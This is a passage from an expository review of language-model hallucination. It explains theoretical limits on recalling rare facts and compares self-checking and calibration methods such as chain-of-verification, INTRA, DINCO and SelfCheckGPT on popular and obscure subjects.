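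### Facts that appear only once in training

The sceptical argument has a mathematical counterpart for arbitrary facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a lower limit on how often certain models state falsehoods. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. If the training text doesn't contain this, the rest of the text probably won't show whether it is true.

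The proof uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If each document states one fact, the chance that the next document will state a new fact is roughly the share of documents in the sample whose fact appears only once. For example, if 200,000 of a million training documents state a fact that appears in no other document, about 20% of further documents from the same source would state facts that the model has not seen.

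A model that imitates this source well must therefore produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly everything in that 20% will be false. With a probability of at least 99%,

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

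where n is the number of training documents. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every truth and the model is perfectly calibrated, the limit in this example is 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%.

The result assumes a simplified setting in which documents come independently from a source that never changes, each document states at most one fact, none contains an error, and the model writes without a prompt. The most important assumption is that the training text gives no reason to think any one unseen statement is more likely than another. This puts the premise that the weights hold no information about the fact in terms of probabilities. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that relaxes this assumption somewhat, but they note that the limit weakens when patterns are strong. For example, if many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and invent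 fewer meals.

They also show that this lower limit can't be much higher. A model can repeat training facts most of the time and otherwise pick unseen statements at random. It can then be nearly calibrated while making false statements at a rate no higher than the share of facts seen only once.

The proof does not imply that a model must invent facts that appear many times in training. Most books and articles are probably mentioned many times, since authors and publishers advertise them, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited room in the weights as one reason, which fits the experiments by Gu and colleagues. The share of facts seen once is therefore only a minimum for the rate at which a model invents facts, and a real model may invent them much more often.

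Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid falsehoods if it were not calibrated. It can't if it makes any statements that were not in its training text, under the same assumptions that truths are rare and unseen statements are indistinguishable. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false, and if it concentrates on one, that one is almost certainly false.

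In the organist example, a model that picks a year at random each time will be wrong 95% of the time. One that always answers 1931 will be either always right or always wrong, with a 95% chance of being always wrong. Within this framework, only a model that never goes beyond its training text makes no errors.

The experimental support comes from simple systems. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which the rate of false statements followed the share of novel facts in the training set, as the theory predicts. Das and Srivastava trained models on customer reviews to predict each word from the few words before it. The more often a model produced text that was not in its training data, the more of its output judges marked as wrong. But the judges were deciding whether the text could pass as a review, which is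 very different from checking a fact such as a birth date.

### From writing errors to judging errors

Those limits concern what a model writes, but a self-check depends on how well it judges claims. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues connected the two by using the model's own probabilities to judge claims.

They imagine an exam in which half the items are true answers and half are randomly chosen wrong ones. The model accepts an answer if the probability that it would write that answer exceeds a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. They then prove that

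error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − δ.

If these numbers differ between questions, the formula uses the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model writes answers above the threshold with how often those answers occur in the text it is imitating.

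For the organist there are 19 wrong years, so the threshold is 1/19, or 5.3%. The model gives each year a probability of 5%, so it rejects all 20. It judges every false item in the exam correctly and every true one incorrectly, so its error rate in judging is 1/2. No year is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate in writing of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/19, or 94.7%. The actual rate is 95%, since the model picks one of the 20 years at random.

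A different threshold would not improve the judging. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues imagine that the right answer is chosen only after training has ended, which makes no difference to a model that never saw it. Suppose the model accepts any 5 of the 20 years. The true year and a randomly chosen false year each have a 5/20 chance of being accepted. Accepting more years reduces errors on the true half of the exam but adds equally many on the false half, so the error rate stays at 1/2. This is the same result as the AUROC of 0.5, and it holds for every arbitrary fact missing from training, however many candidates there are.

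Combining this with Turing's estimate gives a limit for models that answer questions. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate in writing ≥ s − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. If the questions ask for birthdays, each has 364 wrong answers. With a billion examples, s at 20% and δ at zero, the limit is again about 19%. The main assumptions are that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real text, which does contain errors, to make matters worse.

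The formula that links writing to judging implies that a model that often misjudges claims will also often write false ones, but the reverse doesn't follow. For instance, the classifier got the Volvo B58 right although the model kept answering BMW. So a high error rate on a topic doesn't prove that self-checks will fail there. They are certain to fail only to the extent that the weights lack the information.

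### Room for "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala say that hallucination is not inevitable, despite the title of their paper. Their limit applies to models that are calibrated in a special sense, which concerns how closely a model imitates its training text. When a biography in that text mentions the organist's year of birth, it gives a year and hardly ever says "I don't know", so a model that imitates such biographies will give a year too.

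A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors and doesn't violate the theorem. In the organist example, its only reply never appears in the training text, so δ rises to 1 and the lower limit on errors falls below zero. The model imitates the text poorly, but its stated confidence can still be perfectly calibrated, because it can decline to name a year and also say, correctly, that 1931 has a 5% chance.

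Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates: a database of questions and answers, with a calculator attached, that replies "I don't know" to everything else. In a summary on OpenAI's website, they also argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain when uncertain. They say hallucinations persist largely because tests reward guessing.

The database can't judge a claim about the organist either, but it can detect that it has no entry for her without knowing her year of birth. A language model has no list of entries, but its probabilities can similarly indicate whether it knows the year. They are spread evenly over 20 years for the organist, whereas for a famous composer they might put 98% on a single year.

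Suppose a test includes 50 people like the composer and 50 like the organist, and scores each person by the probability the model gives to their most likely year. The composers all score 98% and the organists all score 5%, so the AUROC for telling which questions the model can answer is 1. The AUROC for finding an organist's true year among the 20 candidates is still 0.5. The sceptical argument therefore rules out finding the organist's year, but not telling which questions the model can answer, because whether the weights contain a fact depends on the weights, which the model has.

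Real probabilities may be much less orderly. A model might give 1931 a probability of 70% because the name happens to resemble another one, or 99% because it learned a misprint. Experiments are needed to find out whether models have a reliable sign of their own ignorance, such as a familiarity signal.

A self-check can be useful even when the model has learned nothing about the subject, if the model can detect that gap. A model that detects it has learned nothing about an organist can delete "born in 1931" from her biography, and 19 times out of 20 it will have removed an error. But it can't supply the right year, or confirm the right year if someone else has already written it.

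## How self-checking performs on well-known and on rare subjects

In chain-of-verification, a model questions its own draft and then rewrites it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer to the user's question.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the draft's claims.
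3. It answers those questions, preferably without seeing the draft.
4. It compares the new answers with the draft and writes a revised version.

The same model does all of this from memory. In one example, the user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then answers separate questions about where each was born, giving Chicago, Queens and Boston. The revised list drops Clinton and Bloomberg, keeps Trump and adds Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

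The third step has several versions. If the model writes and answers the questions in one go, with the draft in view, it tends to repeat the draft's errors. It does better when it answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft. In the most thorough version, the model also uses one more prompt per fact to check whether the new answer contradicts the draft. For a biography with ten sentences and 20 facts, that takes 1 + 10 + 2 × 20 = 51 prompts.

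This comparison can go wrong and lead a model to delete a true statement. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a draft that says the US annexed Texas in 1845 and a check that says Texas seceded from Mexico in 1836. They treat the two as inconsistent, but both dates are right, because Texas was independent in between.

### Results with a 2023 model

Most of the tests used Llama 65B, a 2023 Meta model that newer models have long overtaken. It first answered 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", and 17% of the names it listed were right. Chain-of-verification raised that share to 36%. When the model answered a separate question about each person on its lists, it got about 70% right.

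The 17% and the 70% come from different kinds of question. To write the list, the model has to recall who was born in a given city, while to check a name it has to recall where that person was born. Texts about people usually start with the person, and Calderon and colleagues found that models recall facts less well when a question reverses the order of the text. Llama had probably learned many of these birthplaces but failed to use them in its draft.

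In the second test, the model wrote biographies, and an automatic grader compared each fact with Wikipedia. Self-checking raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Much of the improvement came from the extra prompts that look for contradictions. Without them, the share was 63.7%, or 60.8% if the model could see its draft while checking.

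Dhuliawala and colleagues also sorted the people into five groups, from very rare to very frequent. The check improved biographies of both rare and frequent people. Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, still did better on the very rare people but worse on the frequent ones. It also wrote far more, about 41 facts per biography.

### Deleting errors and correcting them

A check can raise the share of right statements by deleting wrong ones or by replacing them with right ones. The averages show which of these happened:

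| Average per answer | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in a list | 0.59 | 0.38 | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Facts in a biography (approximate) | 9.3 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 |

The biography figures come from multiplying the number of facts by the score. In both tests, most of the gain came from deletion. The number of wrong statements fell sharply, but the number of right ones also fell, slightly in one test and clearly in the other. Over all 56 list questions, the model went from about 33 right names and 165 wrong ones to about 21 right and 38 wrong. If it added no new names, it kept 64% of the right ones and 23% of the wrong ones. Deleting names at random would have left the share of right names at 17%, so the check did distinguish right names from wrong ones. But the unchecked draft was better for anyone who wanted as many right names as possible.

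A third test shows some real correction. It used 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. After self-checking, the share of the model's answers that were right rose from 40% to 50%, and the share of all the right answers that it found rose from 38% to 46%. Deleting answers can't produce the second increase. But the researchers had chosen questions that the model could probably answer, so this is evidence of correction on facts it had probably learned.

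The improvement on very rare people may come entirely from deleting claims, as it would have to for the organist's year of birth. The breakdown by rarity gives the share of facts that were right, not the number, so it doesn't rule this out.

### The same procedure on newer models

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, repeated the procedure with four more recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Their 528 prompts were about chemical compounds and crystals. They ranked these by record number in PubChem, a public database in which newer entries have higher numbers, and divided them into four groups.

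The models made no errors in the molecular formulas of the best-known compounds, but 58% of the formulas they gave for the newest group, which included recent drugs such as sotorasib and lenacapavir, were wrong. Over all compounds, the error rate was 1% for GPT-5.5, 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, 20% for DeepSeek and 46% for Qwen.

Chain-of-verification changed little:

| Share of answers that were wrong | Before | After |
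|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Symmetry type of a crystal | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Energy of formation | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The last row allows for a minus sign that the grading program sometimes misread. The first row mostly reflects rare compounds, because 96 of the 98 wrong formulas in the first drafts belonged to the two rarer groups. In that row, the error rate fell by about 13%, while the share of unsupported facts in the 2023 biographies fell by 35%.

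One likely reason for the difference is that these drafts already answered direct questions. Checking the formula of sotorasib means asking for it again, whereas a list of politicians born in New York can be checked with easier questions, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.

A simpler check, in which the models criticised and revised their own answers, did no better. It changed the error rates for formulas and crystals by at most one percentage point. For formation energies, it made 55 right answers wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones, although the misread minus sign may have distorted these counts.

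Polat and colleagues express the result of any such procedure as

errors after = e × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × b,

where e is the share of answers that were wrong at first, d the share of those errors that the check detects, and r the share of detected errors that it repairs. The second part covers the damage: f is the share of right answers that the check wrongly flags, and b the share of those that the revision spoils.

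When a program compared the model's chemical formulas with PubChem and gave the model the right ones, it detected 82% of the errors (d = 0.82), and the model corrected 97% of those (r = 0.97). With an initial error rate of 22% (e = 0.22) and no damage to correct formulas, the equation predicts a final error rate of 4.5%, and the researchers measured about 4%. When the model checks from memory, r is the chance that it finds the right formula on its second attempt, which is close to zero if it never learned that formula. If r is 0.05, a check that still detects 82% of the errors lowers the error rate only from 22% to 21%.

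Self-checking can reduce errors even when the model can't correct them, because the answers it flags can be deleted. Polat and colleagues had a leading reasoning model judge the formulas without tools. It caught 71% of the wrong ones, and 86% of the formulas it flagged were wrong. If 22 of 100 formulas were wrong, the model would flag about 18, of which about 16 would be wrong. Deleting the flagged formulas would leave 82, with an error rate of about 8%.

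This is a good result for a check from memory, since nearly all the errors concerned rare compounds. But it is only partly a test of self-checking, because Qwen made more than half of the errors in the study, and a stronger judge may have learned formulas that Qwen had not.

### Why a high score can mean little

If 15 of 100 claims are true, labeling all 100 false is 85% accurate without any checking. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of true claims, called the base rate.

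Real tests can be even more lopsided. When Ni and colleagues asked models for the birthplaces of basketball players, Llama 3 8B was right 13.4% of the time and Qwen2 7B 9.9%. A check that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time for Llama and 90% for Qwen2. When asked who directed films, an older ChatGPT model was right 94.8% of the time, so a check could have scored about 95% by accepting every answer.

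Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of the better constant answer:

corrected score = accuracy − the larger of (share of true claims, share of false claims).

In a test on claims about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, GPT 5.4 accepted an average of 82% of the true claims and rejected an average of 64% of the false ones. If half the claims are true, its accuracy is 73%, compared with 50% for giving every claim the same answer.

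If only 15 of 100 claims were true, the same model would accept about 12 of those and reject about 54 of the 85 false ones. Its accuracy would be 67%, 18 points lower than if it always answered "false". Only 29% of the 43 claims it accepted would be true. Its verdicts would still be somewhat informative, because about 95% of the claims it rejected would be false.

AUROC doesn't reward constant answers, but it can be misleadingly high when a test mixes famous and obscure subjects. For example, a test might contain 100 claims about famous people, 85 of them true, and 100 claims about obscure people, 15 of them true. A check that looks only at fame, and gives every claim about a famous person the higher score, has an AUROC of 0.85. It scores well because claims about obscure people are usually false, but it can't identify which of them are true. Only a breakdown by popularity reveals this, since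 the check's AUROC within each group is 0.5.

However, obscure subjects don't always bring a low base rate. When a model chooses what to write, it can leave out what it doesn't know, and in *Beyond Questions* GPT-5.4 was most precise about the least popular entities. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports the base rate in a very large collection of model-written answers. Using web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled about five million items from these answers, 65.5% as supported, 22.9% as unsupported and 11.6% as impossible to decide. A check that accepted everything would therefore be right on 74% of the items with a clear label.

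Outside evidence can confirm or contradict a smaller share of claims as subjects become more obscure. Saeed and Razniewski had a model write an encyclopedia from memory, with each article leading to further subjects. Evidence confirmed 94% of the claims close to the starting point but only 56% of those far from it, though it still contradicted fewer than 2% of the remote claims. The researchers conclude that the model wasn't stating more falsehoods about remote subjects and that less evidence was available. But roughly 42% of the remote claims were neither confirmed nor contradicted, and many of those could be false.

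### A breakdown by popularity

Vazhentsev and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from PopQA, broke the answers into atomic claims, and sorted the claims into five groups by the popularity of the subject.

Checks based on the probability of the claim's wording failed for the rarest subjects, though one of them improved steadily as popularity grew. Among the untrained methods, asking Llama whether the claim was true worked best for the rarest subjects but not for more popular ones. INTRA, a classifier trained on Llama's internal activity, came first in all five popularity groups by a statistically significant margin.

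Llama processes each word fragment of a claim in 32 layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that fragment. INTRA uses the middle 12 layers. For each layer, it averages the lists across the claim, giving more weight to the fragments that proved informative in training, and a simple classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is true. A final formula combines the 12 probabilities. On a similar model, this took 0.06 seconds per claim, compared with 0.25 seconds for asking the model in words.

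These results suggest that self-checks do not always fail on rare subjects. Across all popularity groups, INTRA reached an AUROC of 0.893 on PopQA, compared with 0.728 for asking Llama for a verdict and 0.847 for asking the much larger GPT-4.1. Small models evidently contain information about whether such claims are true that is missing from the verdicts they give.

There are two reasons not to conclude that Llama knows the rare facts. First, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA on other PopQA questions. The training and test questions shared no people or templates, but the claims still came from the same model and the same kind of question. Second, on a separate collection of 36,427 claims about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, INTRA had an AUROC of 0.735, which is no better than asking Llama directly (0.738) and lower than GPT-4.1's 0.818.

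The second reason is that Llama wrote the claims it was checking. When it doesn't recognise a person, it guesses, and the guess is usually wrong. A classifier can therefore rank the claims well by detecting that Llama doesn't recognise the person, without any information about the fact being claimed. Such a classifier would do worse on claims written by people who knew their subject. INTRA's AUROC on a set of human-written claims was 0.667, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because those claims also differ in subject and style.

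The two long-tail collections also show how much the base rate of false claims matters. Judging by the results of checks that were close to guessing, about three quarters of the PopQA claims were false, compared with about a fifth in the other collection. Llama's spoken verdicts ranked claims about equally well in both, with AUROCs of 0.728 and 0.738. But averaged over all possible cut-offs, 85% of the flagged claims were false in PopQA and only 32% in the other collection. The same check would be a useful filter for PopQA but would mostly raise false alarms in the other collection.

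### Facts too rare to recall but not to check

INTRA's tests used small models. For larger ones, the best evidence on the effect of rarity comes from Davidson and colleagues, who tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on three subjects. Many sources report the closing value of the S&P 500 share index, fewer report basketball scores, and hardly any still report old lottery numbers. The facts dated from 2002 to 2024, and the web generally has more about recent years.

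As coverage increased, the models passed through three stages. At first they could neither recall a fact nor check it. With somewhat more coverage they could check a proposed answer but not supply one themselves, and with still more they could do both. They reached the last stage earliest for share prices and didn't fully reach it for lottery numbers from any year.

An experiment with invented facts supports this order. Researchers trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 facts such as the cure for an imaginary disease. All of them learned to check the facts before they could recall them. For a while, a model could check the facts well above chance while recalling almost none of them.

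A self-check can work on facts that are somewhat too rare for the model to recall, but it fails on rarer ones. The model's behaviour doesn't show where the boundary lies, because all the models, including GPT-5.4 Nano, judged every proposed answer instead of declining. The results also depend on how wrong the false claims are. The false basketball scores differed from the true ones by up to ten points, and the false lottery draws had two of the five numbers changed. A check that rejects those might still accept a score that is off by one.

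### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

Even a check that can't settle a claim would be useful if its confidence fell as subjects became rarer. In the study by Ni and colleagues, confidence did fall, but not nearly as fast as accuracy:

| Topic | Llama 3 8B: right | Llama 3 8B: confidence | ChatGPT: right | ChatGPT: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors of films | 73% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
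| Performers of songs | 39% | 80% | 73% | 95% |
| Birthplaces of basketball players | 13% | 60% | 35% | 79% |

The films were the most widely known subjects and the basketball players the least. ChatGPT's gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 percentage points for the films and 44 for the basketball players. The topics differ in more than fame, but the gap also narrowed within topics as subjects became better known, because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

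Ni and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the probabilities of the word fragments in an answer, which exaggerates it. Suppose a model gives the first fragment of a surname a probability of 20%, and each of the two remaining fragments 99%, because they follow almost automatically. The average is 73%, although the model gave the whole name a probability of only about 20%. This may explain part of the overconfidence in the table, but it doesn't obviously explain why the gap is so much larger for obscure players than for films.

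Familiarity with the subject seems to raise a model's confidence directly. In seven of nine combinations of model and topic, the subject's fame was more closely related to the model's confidence than to its accuracy. A model may be more confident about a well-known song than about a little-known one even when it hasn't learned who performs either.

A famous answer can also mislead a model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* used multiple-choice questions and grouped the results by how popular the model's chosen option was. Average confidence was between 54% and 59% in every group, but accuracy fell from 45% when the chosen name was little known to 3% when it was very well known. The questions included famous names as wrong options, so the 3% doesn't apply to ordinary questions. Still, the model's confidence was almost no help in detecting when it had chosen a wrong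 answer because the name was famous.

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proposed law that errors increase steadily as a subject's popularity falls, while confidence doesn't fall in proportion. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. If that also holds for facts, part of the problem with rare subjects is a general tendency of models to adjust their confidence too little to the difficulty of the task.

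A subject's popularity can therefore help correct the model's confidence. Ni and colleagues combined that confidence with the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer and the number of articles mentioning both, which improved their predictions of whether an answer was right by about 5% on average. Using the model's own estimates of these popularities also helped.

### What an average can hide

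A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated in its answers about particular groups of people. Suppose it gives 100 answers a confidence of 60%, and 60 of them are right, so its calibration looks perfect. If 50 of the answers are about Americans and 45 of those are right, only 15 of the other 50 are right. The model is underconfident about Americans and badly overconfident about everyone else.

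In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found that models, now old, tended to be more overconfident about rare subjects across their tests. In one test, they asked Mistral 7B when each of about 5,000 people was born, and measured its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Its confidence was close to its accuracy overall, but it was better calibrated for popular people, as measured by the number of Wikipedia links to their articles.

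Calibration varied even more by nationality. It was satisfactory for American and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The breakdowns by popularity and nationality may partly reflect the same cause, since English-language text covers some countries far more thoroughly than others.

Ordinary recalibration can't remove such differences, because it adjusts all answers with the same confidence in the same way. Chen and colleagues therefore used the model's internal activity to sort the questions into eight groups, and recalibrated each group separately. For Mistral's answers about the composers of songs, ordinary recalibration reduced the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between confidence and outcome, from 24.2 to 20.3 on their scale. Recalibrating each group separately reduced it to 19.0.

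In the example with 100 answers, such a correction would raise the confidence to 90% for answers about Americans and lower it to 30% for the rest. The AUROC over all 100 answers would rise from 0.5 to 0.81, and a user would know which answers to look up first. But all 50 answers about the other people would have the same 30% confidence, so the user could not use it to tell the 15 right ones from the 35 wrong ones.

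## Testing a guess with rival claims and repeated answers

Models are too confident about obscure subjects partly because they tend to accept the claims they are given. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) illustrates this suggestibility with the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan. A model that doesn't know who Kang is may give 60% confidence to the claim that Kang was born in 1980. Asked separately about 1990, it may also give 60%. The claims can't both be true, so the two ratings should add up to at most 100%.

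Neither rating looks wrong by itself, since a model with fairly good evidence for 1980 would also give it 60%. But that model should give all the other years combined at most 40%. Asking about rival claims can therefore expose a guess that a single question would not reveal.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested whether models are more suggestible when they lack knowledge. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions. For each question, they collected other answers the model might have given, asked it about each answer separately, and added up its confidence in all of them. If a model can tell when it doesn't know an answer, the total should be around 1 for questions it knows the answer to and near 0 for the rest, where it should reject every candidate.

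Many of the questions Qwen got wrong had totals near 0, but others had totals so high that both the mean and the median were higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This fits the idea that the model accepts rival claims more readily when it has learned little about the subject. But the test compared right answers with wrong ones rather than famous subjects with obscure ones, and lucky guesses counted as knowledge.

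### Dividing by the total

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the total to correct the model's confidence. Their method, DINCO (short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence), has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and produces several rival answers. To check a claim in a biography, it writes false variants of the claim instead.
2. It rates its own answer and each rival in separate prompts.
3. A small language model trained to compare sentences judges which of the claims overlap and which contradict each other.
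4. A program divides the rating of the model's answer by the weighted total of all the ratings.
5. The program averages the result with the share of newly sampled answers that agree with the original one.

The rivals should be answers that the model rates as plausible, because implausible ones would add little to the total. Sampling is an inefficient way to find them, since the model would keep repeating its most likely answers. DINCO therefore uses beam search, which extends several of the most likely wordings in parallel.

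The weights prevent double counting. If two rivals say the same thing in different words, each counts half. If a rival is compatible with the model's answer, it counts for little or nothing. The formula is

corrected rating = rating of the answer / max(1, rating of the answer + sum of weighted rival ratings).

For example, suppose a model answers that Kang was born in 1980 and rates the candidates like this:

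| Birth year | Rating | Weight for overlap | Weight for contradiction | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 (the model's answer) | 0.60 | – | – | 0.60 |
| 1990 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| "The year 1990" | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1985 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1975 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "Around 1980" | 0.70 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The total is 2.17, so the corrected rating is 0.60 / 2.17, or 28%. If one of five newly sampled answers is also 1980, the agreement is 20%, and the final confidence is the average of the two, 24%. For a famous actor, the model might give the right year 95% and all the rivals together 5%. The total would be 1, so the rating would stay at 95%, and if all five sampled answers matched, the final confidence would be about 98%.

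The formula never divides by less than 1, because that would raise the model's confidence. If a model gave its own answer 5% and the rivals 15% in total, dividing by their sum, 0.20, would turn the 5% into 25% only because the model had rated every answer unlikely.

The last step adds different information because the answer a model is most likely to give is often not the one it rates highest. The two answers matched on only 592 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

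DINCO corrects the model's confidence using only the rivals on its list. If 20 birth years are equally likely and the model rates them all alike, a list of five rivals gives the model's answer and each rival a corrected rating of 1/6, or 17%, when the right figure is 1/20, or 5%. The years also still tie, so the correction can't show which one is true.

### What the correction improves

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested DINCO on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, whose authors chose them to be hard for leading models. They gave DINCO five rivals and five samples, and compared it with simpler checks:

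| Check on SimpleQA | GPT-4.1: calibration error | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: calibration error | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the answer is right | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Probability of producing the answer | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |
| DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
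| DINCO without access to probabilities | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |

When GPT-4.1 judged its answers directly, its confidence was off by an average of 55 percentage points. DINCO reduced this error to 9 points. DINCO also ranked answers much better than direct questioning did, but no better than the model's probability of producing the answer, which requires no extra questions.

When a company doesn't reveal the probabilities a model assigns to its words, DINCO has to ask the model to list rival claims and give its ratings in words. In this form, it ranked GPT-4.1's answers less accurately than repeated sampling did, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.750. Someone who only wants to know which answers to look up first would do better to ask the question several times.

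The results on biographies were similar. With Qwen3-8B, the calibration error was 0.433 for direct questioning, 0.162 for agreement across sampled biographies and 0.076 for DINCO. But the AUROC was nearly the same for DINCO (0.767) and agreement (0.771). With Gemma 3 4B, another small model, DINCO was slightly better on both measures. DINCO's scores also correlated more strongly with the share of correct claims in each biography, at 0.52 for Qwen and 0.72 for Gemma, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for agreement.

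On TriviaQA, DINCO improved the ranking. With Qwen3-8B it reached an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.817 for direct questioning and 0.785 for agreement. Agreement still scored lower than DINCO with 100 samples per question. Direct questioning did worse than DINCO partly because it produces many ties. In a third of all pairs of answers, Qwen gave both the same confidence, often close to 100%, so no cut-off could separate them. With DINCO, almost every answer had a different score.

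### Showing the rivals together

Wang and Stengel-Eskin put each rival in a separate prompt. A single prompt would take less compute, but with the whole list in it, the model can make its percentages add up to 100 by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency they want to measure. When they asked GPT-4.1 for ten guesses with probabilities in a single reply, the calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.338 and the AUROC was 0.632.

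Another experiment seems to favour the single prompt. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) describes a leading model that was 93% sure Geoffrey Hinton had received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The winner was Michio Sugeno, who is far less famous. Chhikara had nine models answer questions with and without a list of four options. On SimpleQA, the list reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.450 to 0.037 and raised its accuracy from 35% to 73%.

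But one of the four options was always the right answer. This made the question easier, and a model's confidence needs less correction when the model is right more often. When a model checks its own guess about an obscure person, no one makes sure the right answer is on the list. The list also didn't help on the much easier TriviaQA questions, where GPT-4o's calibration error rose slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083.

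### Asking without showing the claim

An open question, such as "When was she born?", avoids suggestibility because it leaves out the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open questions with yes/no questions in their tests of chain-of-verification, using 55 requests for lists of things such as Mexican animated horror films or orchids found only in Vietnam.

Without any check, 12% of the names Llama 65B listed were right. This rose to 22% when the model checked them with open questions, to 19% with yes/no questions it wrote itself, and to 16% with yes/no questions from a fixed template. Dhuliawala and colleagues say yes/no questions did worse because the model tends to agree with the fact in the question whether or not it is right, though their evidence is a few examples from ChatGPT.

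The gap between 22% and 19% is weak evidence by itself. The checked lists had only about two names each, so three percentage points amount to three or four names in the whole test. The open questions also lost their advantage when the model wrote and answered them with its draft in view. Both forms then gave 15%, perhaps because the draft suggested the answers in either case.

An open question requires the model to recall a fact. If the model can only recognise the fact, it may answer wrongly and cast doubt on a true claim. A yes/no question lets the model rely on recognition, and asking about rival claims as well shows how much weight to give its "yes".

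### Asking the same question again

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when asked again. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this idea to build an early and influential check, *SelfCheckGPT*. They compare the sentence openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". A model was trained on a great deal of text about Messi and will nearly always continue with "footballer", but John Smith could have any occupation, so the continuations vary.

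GPT-3 wrote 238 articles in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. In the most accurate form of the check, a model judges whether each new version supports each sentence of the original article. If 17 of the 20 versions don't support the sentence "She studied in Berlin", it scores 17/20, or 0.85, and is probably invented.

Human readers found 73% of the sentences at least partly wrong, so flagging sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, 93% of the sentences SelfCheckGPT flagged were wrong. Flagging sentences by their low-probability words instead gave at most 88%. Accurate sentences were harder to find. Only 67% of those SelfCheckGPT picked were accurate, compared with 27% for picking at random.

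The model and its errors date from 2023. The test also provides little evidence about very obscure people, because Manakul and colleagues deliberately excluded them by choosing subjects from among the longest Wikipedia articles in their source.

Dhuliawala and colleagues later used SelfCheckGPT to remove doubtful sentences from GPT-3's biographies, and compared the result with chain-of-verification:

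| GPT-3's biographies | Facts per biography | Share supported | Right facts (approximate) | Wrong facts (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 15.6 | 45.3% | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 6.3 | 61.7% | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Chain-of-verification | 9.0 | 68.6% | 6.2 | 2.8 |

SelfCheckGPT removed most of the wrong facts but also nearly half of the right ones, probably partly because it judges whole sentences. Removing a sentence because of a wrong date can also remove a correct birthplace.

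### Measuring how far the answers scatter

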